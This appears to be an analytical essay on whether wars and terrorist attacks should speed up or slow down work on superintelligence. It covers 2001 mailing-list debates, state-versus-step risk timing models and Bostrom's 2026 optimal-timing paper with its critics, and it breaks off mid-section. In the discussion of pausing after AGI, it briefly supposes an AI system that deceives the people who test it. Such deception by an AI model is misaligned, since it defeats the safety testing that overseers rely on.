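# Whether War, Terrorism and Other Catastrophes Should Change the Effort Put into Transformative AI

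## The question and its first answers after September 2001

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. When a war or a terrorist attack makes the world look more dangerous, people who expect such AI within a few decades have to decide whether this is a reason to put more effort into it or less. Some conclude that AI should arrive sooner, either because something worse could destroy the chance of building it or because AI itself would end the danger. Others would move money and people to the immediate threat. Still others think it is unwise to rush a dangerous technology when the world is already dangerous.

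In this report, superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Writers around 2001 mostly spoke of "the Singularity", the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and whatever follows from it, which corresponds roughly to the most extreme form of transformative AI. A global catastrophe causes death or ruin on a world scale, but civilisation may recover from it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about three thousand people and were neither a global nor an existential catastrophe.

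"Effort on AI" also covers two activities that are easy to confuse. Capability work makes AI systems more powerful, while safety work makes powerful systems more likely to do what people want and less likely to cause harm. Someone who wants more safety work because of a war does not necessarily want more capability work.

### The posts of September 2001

Some of the earliest answers come from the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would carry humans past their biological limits. Two days after the attacks, Harvey Newstrom, who had done security work at the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, told the list that he was in shock and asked who else felt devastated. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit then about a year old, replied in *Impact on history* that he was not in shock. He had expected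 events of this kind, and his second reaction to the headlines was relief that they did not report nuclear explosions in New York, Chicago and Washington. He thought that most of the attacks' impact came from people's reactions to them, whereas a nuclear weapon would ruin New York however people reacted. He did not believe that the attacks would change the course of history. With luck, he wrote, "we'll make it to the Singularity inside the decade", and nobody would use weapons of mass destruction on a major city in the meantime, though he would not be surprised if that luck failed.

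Yudkowsky didn't ask anyone on the list to change plans. His own reasons for hurrying predated the attacks by years. In late 1998 he had told the same circle that he was hurrying "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". He thought that if nuclear war did not kill everyone, grey goo, a hypothetical swarm of self-copying microscopic machines that consumes the living world, would do so a few years later. He saw no point in trying to slow nanotechnology, because he believed that would only give it to Saddam Hussein instead of the nanotechnology company Zyvex.

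Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned this into a schedule in which the project should aim to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He described these dates as the probable deadline for developing AI before more destructive technologies, and said explicitly that they were not the most likely dates. He defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system, and counted a war with billions of deaths as "at least a partial failure", which is close to the modern distinction between existential and global catastrophe.

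Billy Brown challenged the premise in a reply to the 1998 post. He found grey goo implausible because even a fairly specialised assembler, a machine that would build things atom by atom, would have more parts than a space shuttle. He therefore expected progress to come in small steps, with no group getting far ahead of the rest. He also expected a better outcome from a large community of near-equals who could restrain one another than from a single being with sudden, unlimited power. Both objections matter because the case for hurrying assumes that grey goo is a deadly threat and that the being who gains such power would be safe.

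In December 2001, K. Eric Drexler made a second argument for speed. He was chairman of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology and worked to limit its dangers. In *Nanotechnology: Six Lessons from Sept. 11*, Drexler (2001) told members that the attacks had strengthened the institute's case for developing advanced nanotechnology quickly. He argued that as the world's technical infrastructure improves, a project to develop nanotechnology can be smaller and cheaper, and therefore easier to hide. He thought it better to develop the technology early, while the work is still expensive and conspicuous.

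That argument has merit, but it depends very little on September 11. The growing ease of concealment would favour early development even without the attacks, which add only vivid proof that some people are willing to abuse technology. Drexler's first three lessons all confirm positions that Foresight already held, and his letter asks for donations, so a reader may discount them a little. Faster development of nanotechnology would also leave less time to work on preventing deliberate abuse. Drexler thought that methods for doing so would take "years, even decades" to develop, and that Foresight's existing guidelines dealt mainly with accidents. He asked members to start on prevention at once, but did not weigh the lost time against the lower risk of concealed development.

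Drexler wanted to speed up the same technology that Yudkowsky wanted to outrun. This contrast shows a problem with the argument that people should hurry because the world is dangerous. Danger alone does not determine which technology to speed up, or whether speeding up any of them would help.

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether the danger has grown, whether something could interrupt AI research, and where additional effort would do the most good. List members disagreed about all three, often within a single post.

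### Has the danger grown?

In September 2001, Yudkowsky answered that the attacks had changed little or nothing. He had already expected such attacks, so he learned little from them. Mike Linksvayer (2001), in *Re: Impact on history*, reported almost the same first reaction but drew a gloomier conclusion. He would be astonished if the world reached the Singularity without an attack on a city with weapons of mass destruction, and he urged intelligent people to treat the September attacks, which he called a "pin prick", as a warning and make contingency plans. The two men disagreed about how dangerous the next ten years were already going to be before the attacks.

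Other members saw the attacks as one point on a trend. In *Re: Posthuman Politics*, Dan Clemmensen (2001) objected to a sceptic that the hijackers had fought with Boeing 757s, not penknives, and called this an extreme case of technology multiplying an individual's power. Brian Atkins (2001) of the Singularity Institute, in *Re: MORALITY*, called four airliners a very small example of what might come as AI, nanotechnology and more advanced biological weapons drew near. If they were right, the danger was growing before September 11 and would have kept growing without the attacks. The attacks would then be evidence about the trend, but how far one such event should move an estimate is a separate question.

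Peter McCluskey (2001), in *changing our agenda*, complained that few members of the list seemed willing to change their beliefs in response to new evidence, and described how his own had changed. He had dropped his interest in stopping hate-crime laws, planned to criticise moderate religions less, and now thought that American support for the Afghans who fought the Soviet Union had been a mistake. None of these changes concerned AI, and the attacks do seem to have been evidence about religion, foreign policy and the motives of terrorists, and only remotely about when superintelligence would arrive or how safe it would be.

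Even a large and proven rise in danger does not settle the decision about AI. The decision also depends on whether AI would remove the danger, and on whether the danger adds up with every year of waiting (later writers call this a state risk) or comes once, with the arrival of superintelligence itself (a step risk).

### Could anything interrupt the research?

An event can threaten AI research without making extinction more likely, while an engineered disease might raise the odds of extinction for years without disrupting any laboratory. John Clark, another member of the list, said that almost nothing could stop the Singularity. J. R. Molloy (2001), in *Protecting The Singularity*, liked the idea but warned against overconfidence. Hardly anyone had heard of the Singularity yet, and Molloy expected opposition to grow as the news spread, above all from religious extremists. He wanted the hardware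 and the financial world that paid for it to be protected, and hoped they would be protected better than the World Trade Center had been.

In *Re: changing our agenda*, Spike Jones (2001) thought that an advanced society could overcome a hundred-to-one spending disadvantage against attackers, but that it might face odds of a million to one or worse in defending some of its infrastructure. He worried most about the power grid. Of the losses in the attacks, the destroyed buildings mattered less to him than "the loss of the brains". Jones was answering McCluskey, who doubted that the attacks would depress national output for more than a few weeks, since most wars and natural disasters seemed to have little effect on economic activity or even to raise it. Both could be right, because a country's output can recover quickly while a small field that depends on a few people or sites does not.

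Several members feared governments more than terrorists. Michael Wiik (2001), in *Re: TERRORISM*, thought Clark was wrong because legislators could easily outlaw the Singularity. He imagined a film-industry lobbyist having the Singularity's inventor arrested for infringing a script. Samantha Atkins (2001) made the point seriously in *Re: The endgame is near*, asking how she was to reach her goals if the response to the attacks brought a locked-down internet, a near-ban on open-source software and constant surveillance of what she wrote and said. On this view, the attacks harm research through the laws that follow. Yudkowsky's plan had allowed for similar restrictions. He thought a complete and enforceable American ban on AI research unlikely, but foresaw rules awkward enough to push the project to Australia or China.

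On 15 October, Yudkowsky predicted that the Singularity would most likely occur between 2008 and 2010, with the probability falling below 5% at 2005 and at 2020, provided that world events continued more or less as usual. The next day he widened the range to 2005–2025 for a world without an organised drive towards the goal. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, but wrote that only a nuclear war or a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, could delay the Singularity until 2050, and that regulation and starved capital markets could not.

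His forecast was wrong, and the exceptions he had allowed for can't explain why, since there was no nuclear war and no uprising against technology. He misjudged how the research would go in ordinary times. Other forecasts that treat disasters as the main source of uncertainty could fail for the same reason.

### Where does the next unit of effort do most good?

Even if the danger has grown and research is vulnerable, whether anyone should work harder on AI, or drop it for something more urgent, depends on what one more hour or dollar would change.

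James Rogers (2001), in *The endgame is near*, came closest to arguing in these terms. After a week of posts about whom to bomb, he told the list that it had lost its perspective. Its members had negligible influence on government policy, so the time they spent on military strategy achieved nothing. But they did have some ability to build technologies that could make such threats permanently obsolete, which he called the ultimate trump cards. Destroying terrorism, he wrote, would be "merely a draw". He concluded that because members had very little time to spend, they should use it where they had leverage.

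Rogers's argument about leverage holds up well, but he assumes what he needs to show about trump cards, and Samantha Atkins challenged him on this. She replied that most participants admitted they had no idea whether the Singularity would mean that everybody won or that humans became obsolete and died out. She asked why this endgame should then win, regardless of what the public wanted or knew. She also doubted that people who turned their backs on the world could build something that improved it. Rogers's post shows only that armchair generalship was a poor use of time, which he could show without proving that AI research was the best use.

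Yudkowsky's position was less single-minded than his first post suggests. On 13 September he opposed any military response that did not reach the people responsible, and predicted that the cycle of attack and reprisal would continue until technological change, including the Singularity, removed the causes or effects of terrorism. He conceded that breaking up the large terrorist cells would reduce the risk of an attack with weapons of mass destruction for at least several years. A day later he accepted a ground war to remove the Taliban, chiefly to delay terrorists from obtaining such weapons, and called rogue states destabilising forces in the years before the Singularity. Seeking this delay was compatible with his wish to reach the Singularity quickly, because the government would fight the war while a few programmers worked towards the Singularity.

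Rogers's advice was reasonable for a programmer with no political influence, though it would have been absurd for a defence minister, because "effort" means different things for different people. A government has money, soldiers and laws, and can pursue terrorists and fund research in the same year. A company has chips and engineers. A donor chooses between grants, and a researcher chooses how to use the years of a career, most of which would be little use in hunting terrorist cells.

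Forecasts of when AI will arrive also change which efforts look worthwhile. In October Yudkowsky urged people to practise planning as if everything they did had to be complete by 2008. Stephan Vladimir Bugaj objected that this was short-sighted, since it would take about six years just to persuade the small group needed to begin any serious change. Yudkowsky replied that if the groundwork took longer than the time available, "then you fail". But planning to such a tight deadline rules out every slow project, and some of those projects would have had time to mature, since 2008 passed without a Singularity.

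It also mattered that hardly anyone in 2001 had to choose between capability work and safety work. In 2000, Yudkowsky had rejected any attempt to coerce anyone else who might build the first AI, because he thought it would only make the situation worse. All he could do, he wrote, was set down what he knew about Friendly AI, his name for AI that reliably does good, and "try to *be* the first". His project combined the two kinds of work. For a donor who can fund either one alone, "more effort on AI because the world is dangerous" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which to fund.

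A few years later, *Cold-War Disarmament Activism* (Fox, 2006) posed the hardest challenge to spending anything on the problem. In this post to SL4, another mailing list about the Singularity, Joshua Fox observed that most people who wanted humanity to survive the Cold War gave nothing to the disarmament movement, yet the danger fell sharply. Disarmament might even have made war more likely by upsetting the balance of terror. By analogy, a person who weighed the uncertainties might keep their time and money and hope for the best. Fox raised this as a problem for the Singularity movement to answer, and called analogies imperfect. This one rests on a single good outcome, from which we can't tell whether the risk was low, the activists helped, or the world was lucky.

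The sums involved were small. Foresight's appeal after the attacks sought $50,000 in donations to earn a matching grant. The institute's copy of Drexler's letter includes a running tally, which stood at $24,439 the day before the deadline and passed the target on the last day. Only a handful of people held this debate in 2001, and the Singularity Institute's founding plan called for one or two full-time developers at the start. Some of the debaters were still arguing about AI in January 2026, when Yudkowsky discussed it with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the occasion as a reminder of the old list. In 2026 some of the world's largest companies build the most advanced AI systems and governments treat them as a matter of national power, so a decision to hurry, pause or divert effort can affect whole industries.

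## The argument that continuing danger favours earlier AI

Yudkowsky, in racing against nanotechnology, and Rogers, in hoping to make terrorism obsolete, both assumed that risk accumulates in a dangerous world until something ends the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave more exact terms for this in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a particular condition and grows for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls a transition risk in *The Precipice* (2020), comes from passing into a new condition.

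EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. If nobody deflects them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because it has another year to do so. Large nuclear arsenals create a state risk in the same way. The arrival of superintelligence is perhaps the clearest case of a step risk, since the threat appears only when the transition begins, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. We therefore have a continuing reason to end a state risk soon, but no such reason to hurry or postpone a step.

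With these terms, the argument for hurrying runs as follows:

1. The world runs a background hazard. In every year there is some probability, h, of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI.
2. Superintelligence that works as its makers intend would end this hazard, or come close to ending it.
3. Until then, each year of waiting adds another year of exposure.
4. So, other things being equal, the higher the hazard, the earlier superintelligence should arrive.

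The first premise is hard to deny, though people disagree widely about the size of h. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes a prominent view that technological progress has raised the risk, above all through nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI. On that view, humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it will either reach safety or perish. The second premise is much more doubtful and needs separate discussion.

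Even if all its premises are true, the argument holds only "other things being equal", and waiting may also make the launch of superintelligence safer. If it does, each extra year adds some state risk and removes some step risk. In 2014 Bostrom accepted that the world faced state risks and still did not want to hurry. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on his book, he thought fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable, largely because he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. Whether continuing danger favours earlier AI therefore depends on how large the danger is compared with the rate at which waiting makes AI safer.

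### The timing rule

Let q(t) be the chance that a superintelligence launched in year t goes well, and suppose for now that h is constant. Humanity survives a short interval dt with probability 1 − h dt, and multiplying these probabilities together over t years gives exp(−ht). A good outcome requires both that humanity survives until the launch and that the launch goes well, so the overall chance of success is

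P(t) = exp(−ht) × q(t).

The slope of this function is exp(−ht) × [q′(t) − h q(t)], where q′(t) is the yearly improvement in q. The slope is positive while q′(t)/q(t) is greater than h and negative once it is smaller. If the improvement slows down over time, as it does when researchers solve the easier problems first, the best date is the one at which

q′(t)/q(t) = h.

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a good launch by a larger proportion than the background hazard reduces it.

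The rule comes from "A simple model of AGI deployment risk", Binder's 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Binder with this minimalist trade-off between accumulated state risk and a single transition risk.

Binder's model treats all good outcomes as equally good, leaves out outcomes worse than extinction, and assumes that anyone who tries to build superintelligence succeeds. Binder defends the last simplification by arguing that a failed attempt that has little downside would not change whether trying is worthwhile.

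If only superintelligence could ever bring the hazard h down to zero, and without it h never falls below some positive floor, the model implies that humanity should eventually launch it, however dangerous it remains. Extinction would otherwise be certain in the long run, and any gamble is better than that. But someone who thinks that disarmament, better vaccines or wiser institutions could also eliminate the hazard over a century or two has no reason to accept a terrible gamble at the end of that time.

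### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the rule behaves. Suppose that a launch today would carry a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, and that safety work shrinks this risk by a factor of e every ten years, or a little under 10% a year. Then

q(t) = 1 − 0.2 exp(−t/10).

The table gives the best launch date for each of several levels of hazard and compares it with launching in year 30 whatever the level. All the figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real hazard or risk from AI.

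| Background hazard per year | Best launch date | Risk from AI at that date | Overall success at the best date | Overall success if launch stays at year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | year 30 | 1.0% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.2% | year 23 | 2.0% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| 0.5% | year 14 | 4.8% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| 1% | year 8 | 9.1% | 84.0% | 73.3% |
| 2.5% | at once | 20.0% | 80.0% | 46.7% |

The argument for hurrying is correct that greater continuing danger favours earlier AI. When the hazard doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, the best date becomes about seven years earlier, which seems like a strong reason to change plans.

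Yet moving the launch earlier after the hazard doubles raises the chance of success by only about 0.4 percentage points. The chance of success changes little near the best launch date, because launching a few years late slightly lowers the chance of surviving until launch but makes the AI safer, which offsets most of the loss. Doubling the hazard lowers the chance of success by nearly three percentage points if the launch date stays the same, so changing the AI schedule cannot undo most of the harm from a more dangerous world.

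This reassurance weakens as the hazard rises. At a hazard of 1% a year, holding to year 30 loses almost eleven points, and at 2.5% it loses about 33. On these assumptions, someone who believes that the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI is at least 1% has a serious argument for developing AI sooner. For someone who puts that chance at a fraction of 1%, whether it has doubled matters much less than it appears to.

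Suppose, in the same example, that the hazard stays at 0.1% and more safety work makes the AI risk fall twice as fast. The best date moves from year 30 to about year 18, and the overall chance of success rises from 96.1% to 97.7%. That gain is about four times as large as the gain from choosing the right date after the hazard doubles. A person who wants superintelligence sooner because the world is dangerous could therefore reasonably put money into safety work rather than capability work, if money can speed up any safety work.

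### Dangers that pass, and dangers that civilisation survives

The argument so far assumes a constant hazard, which is a poor description of a war. When the hazard varies over time, the rule uses its value around the launch date. The hazard before the earliest possible launch multiplies the chance of success by the same factor for every candidate date, so it cannot change their ranking.

Suppose a war will end within three years and has a 2% chance of ending civilisation for good, and that nobody can launch superintelligence for ten years. The war reduces the chance of success to 98% of what it would have been, whether the launch comes in year 10, 20 or 30. That risk is a good reason to try to stop the war, but it gives no reason to prefer a launch in year 10 to one in year 20.

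The point often holds even when a launch during the crisis is possible. If the hazard in the example is 1% a year for the first five years and the normal 0.1% after that, the best launch date is still year 30. Waiting is better even during the crisis because safety work improves the odds of a good launch by more than 1% in each of those five years. The crisis lowers the overall chance of success from about 96% to about 92%, and launching early would lower it further.

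A danger that still lies ahead can be a reason to build superintelligence sooner. If the hazard were to jump from 0.1% to 1% at year 20 and stay there, the best date would be year 20, just before the jump. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan relied on the same reasoning about timing. The reasoning was sound, but the plan failed because its forecast about nanotechnology was wrong. People who argue for speed after a terrorist attack often cite only the attack. They also need a reason to think that the danger will still be there, or will be worse, when superintelligence could arrive.

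The other restriction comes from the definition of h, which counts only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a crisis doubles the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 2%, and that one such war in fifty would end civilisation permanently. The crisis then adds 0.02 percentage points to h. If h was 0.1% before the crisis, this makes the best date less than two years earlier. An alarming rise in the risk of war can therefore change h very little. How far a particular attack or war should move either number is a separate question.

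### Whose hazard?

Binder noticed that most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or that of their country or ideals, than about the survival of humanity. A government that fears nuclear attack faces a hazard well above h, since a war could destroy it while most of the world survived. In the example, a decision-maker who counts only the 0.1% hazard to humanity waits until the AI risk is down to about 1%. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch with the AI risk at 9%. This would be rational by its own standards, but the rest of the world would bear most of the risk.

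As a result, publishing safety research can raise the chance of catastrophe. Suppose inventors publish a new technique that cuts the risk of a launch from 12% to 6%. Humanity as a whole should keep waiting, because 6% is still far above 1%, but the frightened government, which would have held back at 12%, now goes ahead. Binder calls this a risk compensation effect. It means that the timing rule can explain why a threatened state might hurry without justifying the decision.

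### Bostrom's models for people now alive

In 2026 Bostrom returned to the question from a person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of people who already exist and gives no weight to bringing future generations into being. He contrasts this with an impersonal perspective, which counts everyone who might ever live. He also sets aside considerations he calls arcane, such as the possibility that the world is a simulation.

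From this standpoint, the main background danger is ordinary death. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine improves radically. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

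A limit of 97% looks absurd, and Bostrom doesn't offer it as a policy. It follows almost entirely from the ratio of 1,400 to 40. His timing models are more informative, and the first of them closely resembles Binder's. People die at a yearly rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, until the launch, and at 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of the launch starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety work proceeds. The launch date that gives the longest expected life is

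t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after, and where a negative answer means launching at once.

If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year (nearly the same as in the worked example above), someone who wants humanity to survive and faces a background hazard of 0.1% would wait about 30 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes almost identical assumptions about AI but finds that the best wait is about eight months. The results differ because the paper uses a 2.5% chance of death for each person instead of a 0.1% chance of extinction, and a moral view that makes each person's chance of death the relevant number.

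The best wait grows with the starting risk, to 9.4 years at 50% and 13.8 years at 80%, if safety still improves by 10% a year. Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, since in one case the work is soon done and in the other waiting achieves little. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of only 1% a year, the model has people launch immediately. (At 95% and 1% a year the published table gives a wait of 14.3 years. A reader who rebuilt the model pointed out that it should be about 31.4, and the formula confirms the correction.)

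Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows their effect when safety improves by 10% a year.

| What the model includes | Best wait, starting risk 20% | Best wait, starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years |
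| The same, with extra years worth less to people who already expect many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

These changes matter less than one might expect. Bostrom's models often favour waiting for years, but in the last model, a launch at the best date would still carry a risk of about 18% if the starting risk were 20%, and about 21% if it were 50%.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom's most practical advice comes from a model in which safety progress is uneven. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its forerunners. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research, so he expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. He assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and then ever more slowly.

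In one scenario AGI is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year both before it arrives and for several years after the initial burst. The best pause after AGI arrives is then 3.6 months if the starting risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and three years if it is 80%. If the decision-maker can also shorten the five years of development, and the starting risk is 20%, it is best to skip them entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom describes this approach of reaching AGI quickly and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

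At the rates he assumes, the slower plan launches after 5.3 years at a risk of about 8%, and the faster one after 1.3 years at a risk of about 10%. Two percentage points of added risk seems modest for launching four years sooner, if one believes in the burst. But the burst is an assumption, with no data behind its size, and the advice to hurry depends heavily on it. If the real system turns out to be hard to study, or deceives the people who test it, developers who hurried will have given up years of steady work for a few months that yield much less than expected. They would also have to be willing to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping.

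In another model, the developers don't know how risky their system is but learn about the risk from tests, which more dangerous systems fail more often. No single launch date is then best, and under a good policy the developers launch soon if the tests go well and wait if they go badly. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

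He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. The work may move underground or to less cooperative states, and an exemption for national security could move it from civilian laboratories to military ones. Chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. A short moratorium may become a permanent ban, and enforcing it could require a dangerous system of control. A pause would also leave humanity facing dangers unrelated to AI for longer, which is the argument from state risk.

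Bostrom thinks the form of the pause matters a great deal. He most favours a leading developer using up its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He puts current leads at a few months, so such a pause may be short. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more of the dangers on his list, and a worldwide prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. He sees more promise in a limited agreement under which, say, American and Chinese projects suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

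One reader objected that most of the list describes pauses that fail, and that a pause that also halted progress in chips and algorithms would avoid several of the problems. That is true, but campaigners for a pause can't be sure of getting a good one. The list is most useful as a set of requirements for a pause. It gives no probabilities, so it can't show that seeking one would do more harm than good.

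### What a more dangerous world does to these models

Bostrom tests the effect of a rise in danger by doubling the yearly death rate from 1/40 to 1/20 at the moment when AGI becomes available. In the five-year scenario, the best pause stays at 3.6 months if the starting risk is 20%, and falls from three years to 1.3 years if it is 80%. Bostrom calls the effect fairly modest and says that a larger rise in danger would have a larger effect. But a doubling is already enormous, since with about eight billion people alive, an extra 2.5% a year means some 200 million additional deaths.

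Conversely, if ageing became treatable without AGI and the death rate fell to 1/1,400, the best pause in the same scenario would grow from 3.6 months to 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 1.3 to 6.1 years for a starting risk of 50%. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could make the best date considerably later. A commenter complained, with some justification, that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely the breakthrough is.

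The person-affecting view gives war more weight in one respect than a view concerned only with humanity's survival. In a comment under his LessWrong forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom noted that a big nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of global order could be devastating for existing people even if humanity recovered in the long run. Such events raise m₀ but add little to h.

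Suppose the world faces a lasting 5% yearly chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity, and that superintelligence would remove it. This adds half a percentage point to everyone's yearly chance of dying. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait in the length-of-life model drops from 9.4 years to about eight. Even so grave a danger shortens the wait by less than a year and a half, because the death rate is already high. Conversely, Bostrom wrote that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the same view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

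### Häggström's objection and Bostrom's replies

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his own views about AI, found the paper alarming. *Full speed ahead!* objects first to its exclusive focus on people now alive, which Häggström finds very uncharacteristic of a philosopher known for defending the interests of the far future. Bostrom states this limit openly and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, but Häggström regards the statement as a "deniability clause". He argues that readers will take away the bold message that the world should hurry, and that Bostrom, when challenged, can retreat to the modest claim that he only calculated what one moral view implies. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which analysis to publish now and which to postpone to a future that may never come.

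He also objects that the models measure people's well-being but largely leave out their preferences. He thinks most people would react with disbelief if offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030, and he rejects overriding them for their own good as paternalism. Finally, he objects that the paper never mentions consent. He doesn't demand unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban, but he thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a risk.

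Bostrom's published replies address commenters on LessWrong rather than Häggström, but several of those commenters raised the same points. Jan Kulveit had also predicted that people would use the paper as a motte-and-bailey. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. He wrote that he would not call the person-affecting stance correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more complex moral view, and that it is worth finding out what each component implies before combining them.

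That is a fair defence of the calculation, since philosophers often work this way, but a weaker defence of the presentation. Bostrom states the person-affecting stance in his abstract, but he makes the comparison with surgery without qualification in the abstract's opening sentence and again in the conclusion. A patient who chooses an operation risks only his own life, whereas here a failure would also kill people who had refused, along with every later generation. When Kulveit complained that the analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences, Bostrom answered that one can examine the trade-offs to help a patient decide without claiming the right to decide for him. This does not answer Häggström's demand for consent, because Bostrom doesn't say who the patient is when the operation is performed on everybody at once.

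However, Bostrom's change of direction may be a little less surprising than it has seemed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, his 2014 chapter already made the point that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, since people now alive will probably die within a century and advanced technology might save them. His 2026 paper develops that point at length, but does not withdraw his earlier judgement that, for the survival of humanity, the step risk from AI outweighs the state risks of waiting.

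Another commenter challenged the 97% threshold with a thought experiment. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of a random 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet it is arguably better, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the threshold concerns only life expectancy, which a launch could raise and still be unacceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance. Both replies are reasonable, and both imply that life expectancy is a poor guide to whether anyone should launch.

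The same commenter rebuilt the length-of-life model for people who would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best time to launch moves from eight months away to 11 years away. People who waited that long would expect to live about 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they launched at the date best for themselves alone. Every launch date in Bostrom's corresponding table becomes at least four years later, and many become ten to twenty years later. The commenter admits that the method is crude, and the extra delay gains nothing where safety work makes no progress. But willingness to give up a tenth of expected lifespan for future generations delays the launch far more than a lasting 5% yearly risk of a war that kills a tenth of humanity would bring it forward.

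## How far one attack or war should change the estimate of danger

The timing rule depends on how dangerous the world will be when someone could launch superintelligence. A past attack affects the decision only if it changes the forecast of that danger. It may reveal an underestimated danger or set off new ones, such as a war of retaliation. People who already expected such an attack, as Yudkowsky did in 2001, learn little from it compared with people who had thought one nearly impossible.

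### What one attack teaches

Suppose that attacks of a certain size happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and that one attack doesn't make the next more or less likely. The number of attacks in t years then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt. Nobody knows λ, so we describe our beliefs about it with a gamma distribution, which has a shape a, a rate b and a mean of a/b. After k attacks in t years, our beliefs still follow a gamma distribution, and the new mean is

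(a + k)/(b + t).

We treat the prior belief like a record of *a* attacks in *b* years and add the new record to it. The table compares two people who both expect 0.05 attacks per year, or one every twenty years. One holds this belief weakly, as if it came from 40 years of experience, and the other holds it strongly, as if it came from 400 years.

| Prior | Shape and rate | Estimate before | After a year with one attack | After a year with none |
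|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 and 40 | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Strong | 20 and 400 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.050 |

The same attack raises one person's estimate by 46% and the other's by less than 5%, and neither has made a mistake. People often disagree about how much an attack should change their minds because they disagree about how much they knew beforehand.

Each year without an attack should lower the estimate slightly, and after an attack it takes 19 such years to bring either person's estimate back to 0.05. Someone who raises the estimate after every attack but never lowers it in between will grow steadily more alarmed, however safe the world is.

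The calculation assumes that attacks are independent, which may be wrong. Mohler (2014) cites models of "self-exciting" terrorist activity, in which one attack makes others more likely for a while. If attacks do cluster this way, an attack would justify a larger revision to the estimate of danger for the following months, but not for a launch date many years away.

### Was September 11 a freak event?

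In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 to assess how surprising the size of the September 11 attack on New York was. That attack killed 2,749 people in their data, more than five times as many as the next deadliest, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people in 2007.

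They removed the New York attack and drew thousands of random samples from the rest. They fitted a curve to the attacks in each sample that killed at least ten people, describing how quickly attacks become rarer as the death toll rises. They then used each curve to calculate the chance of at least one attack as large as the one they had removed.

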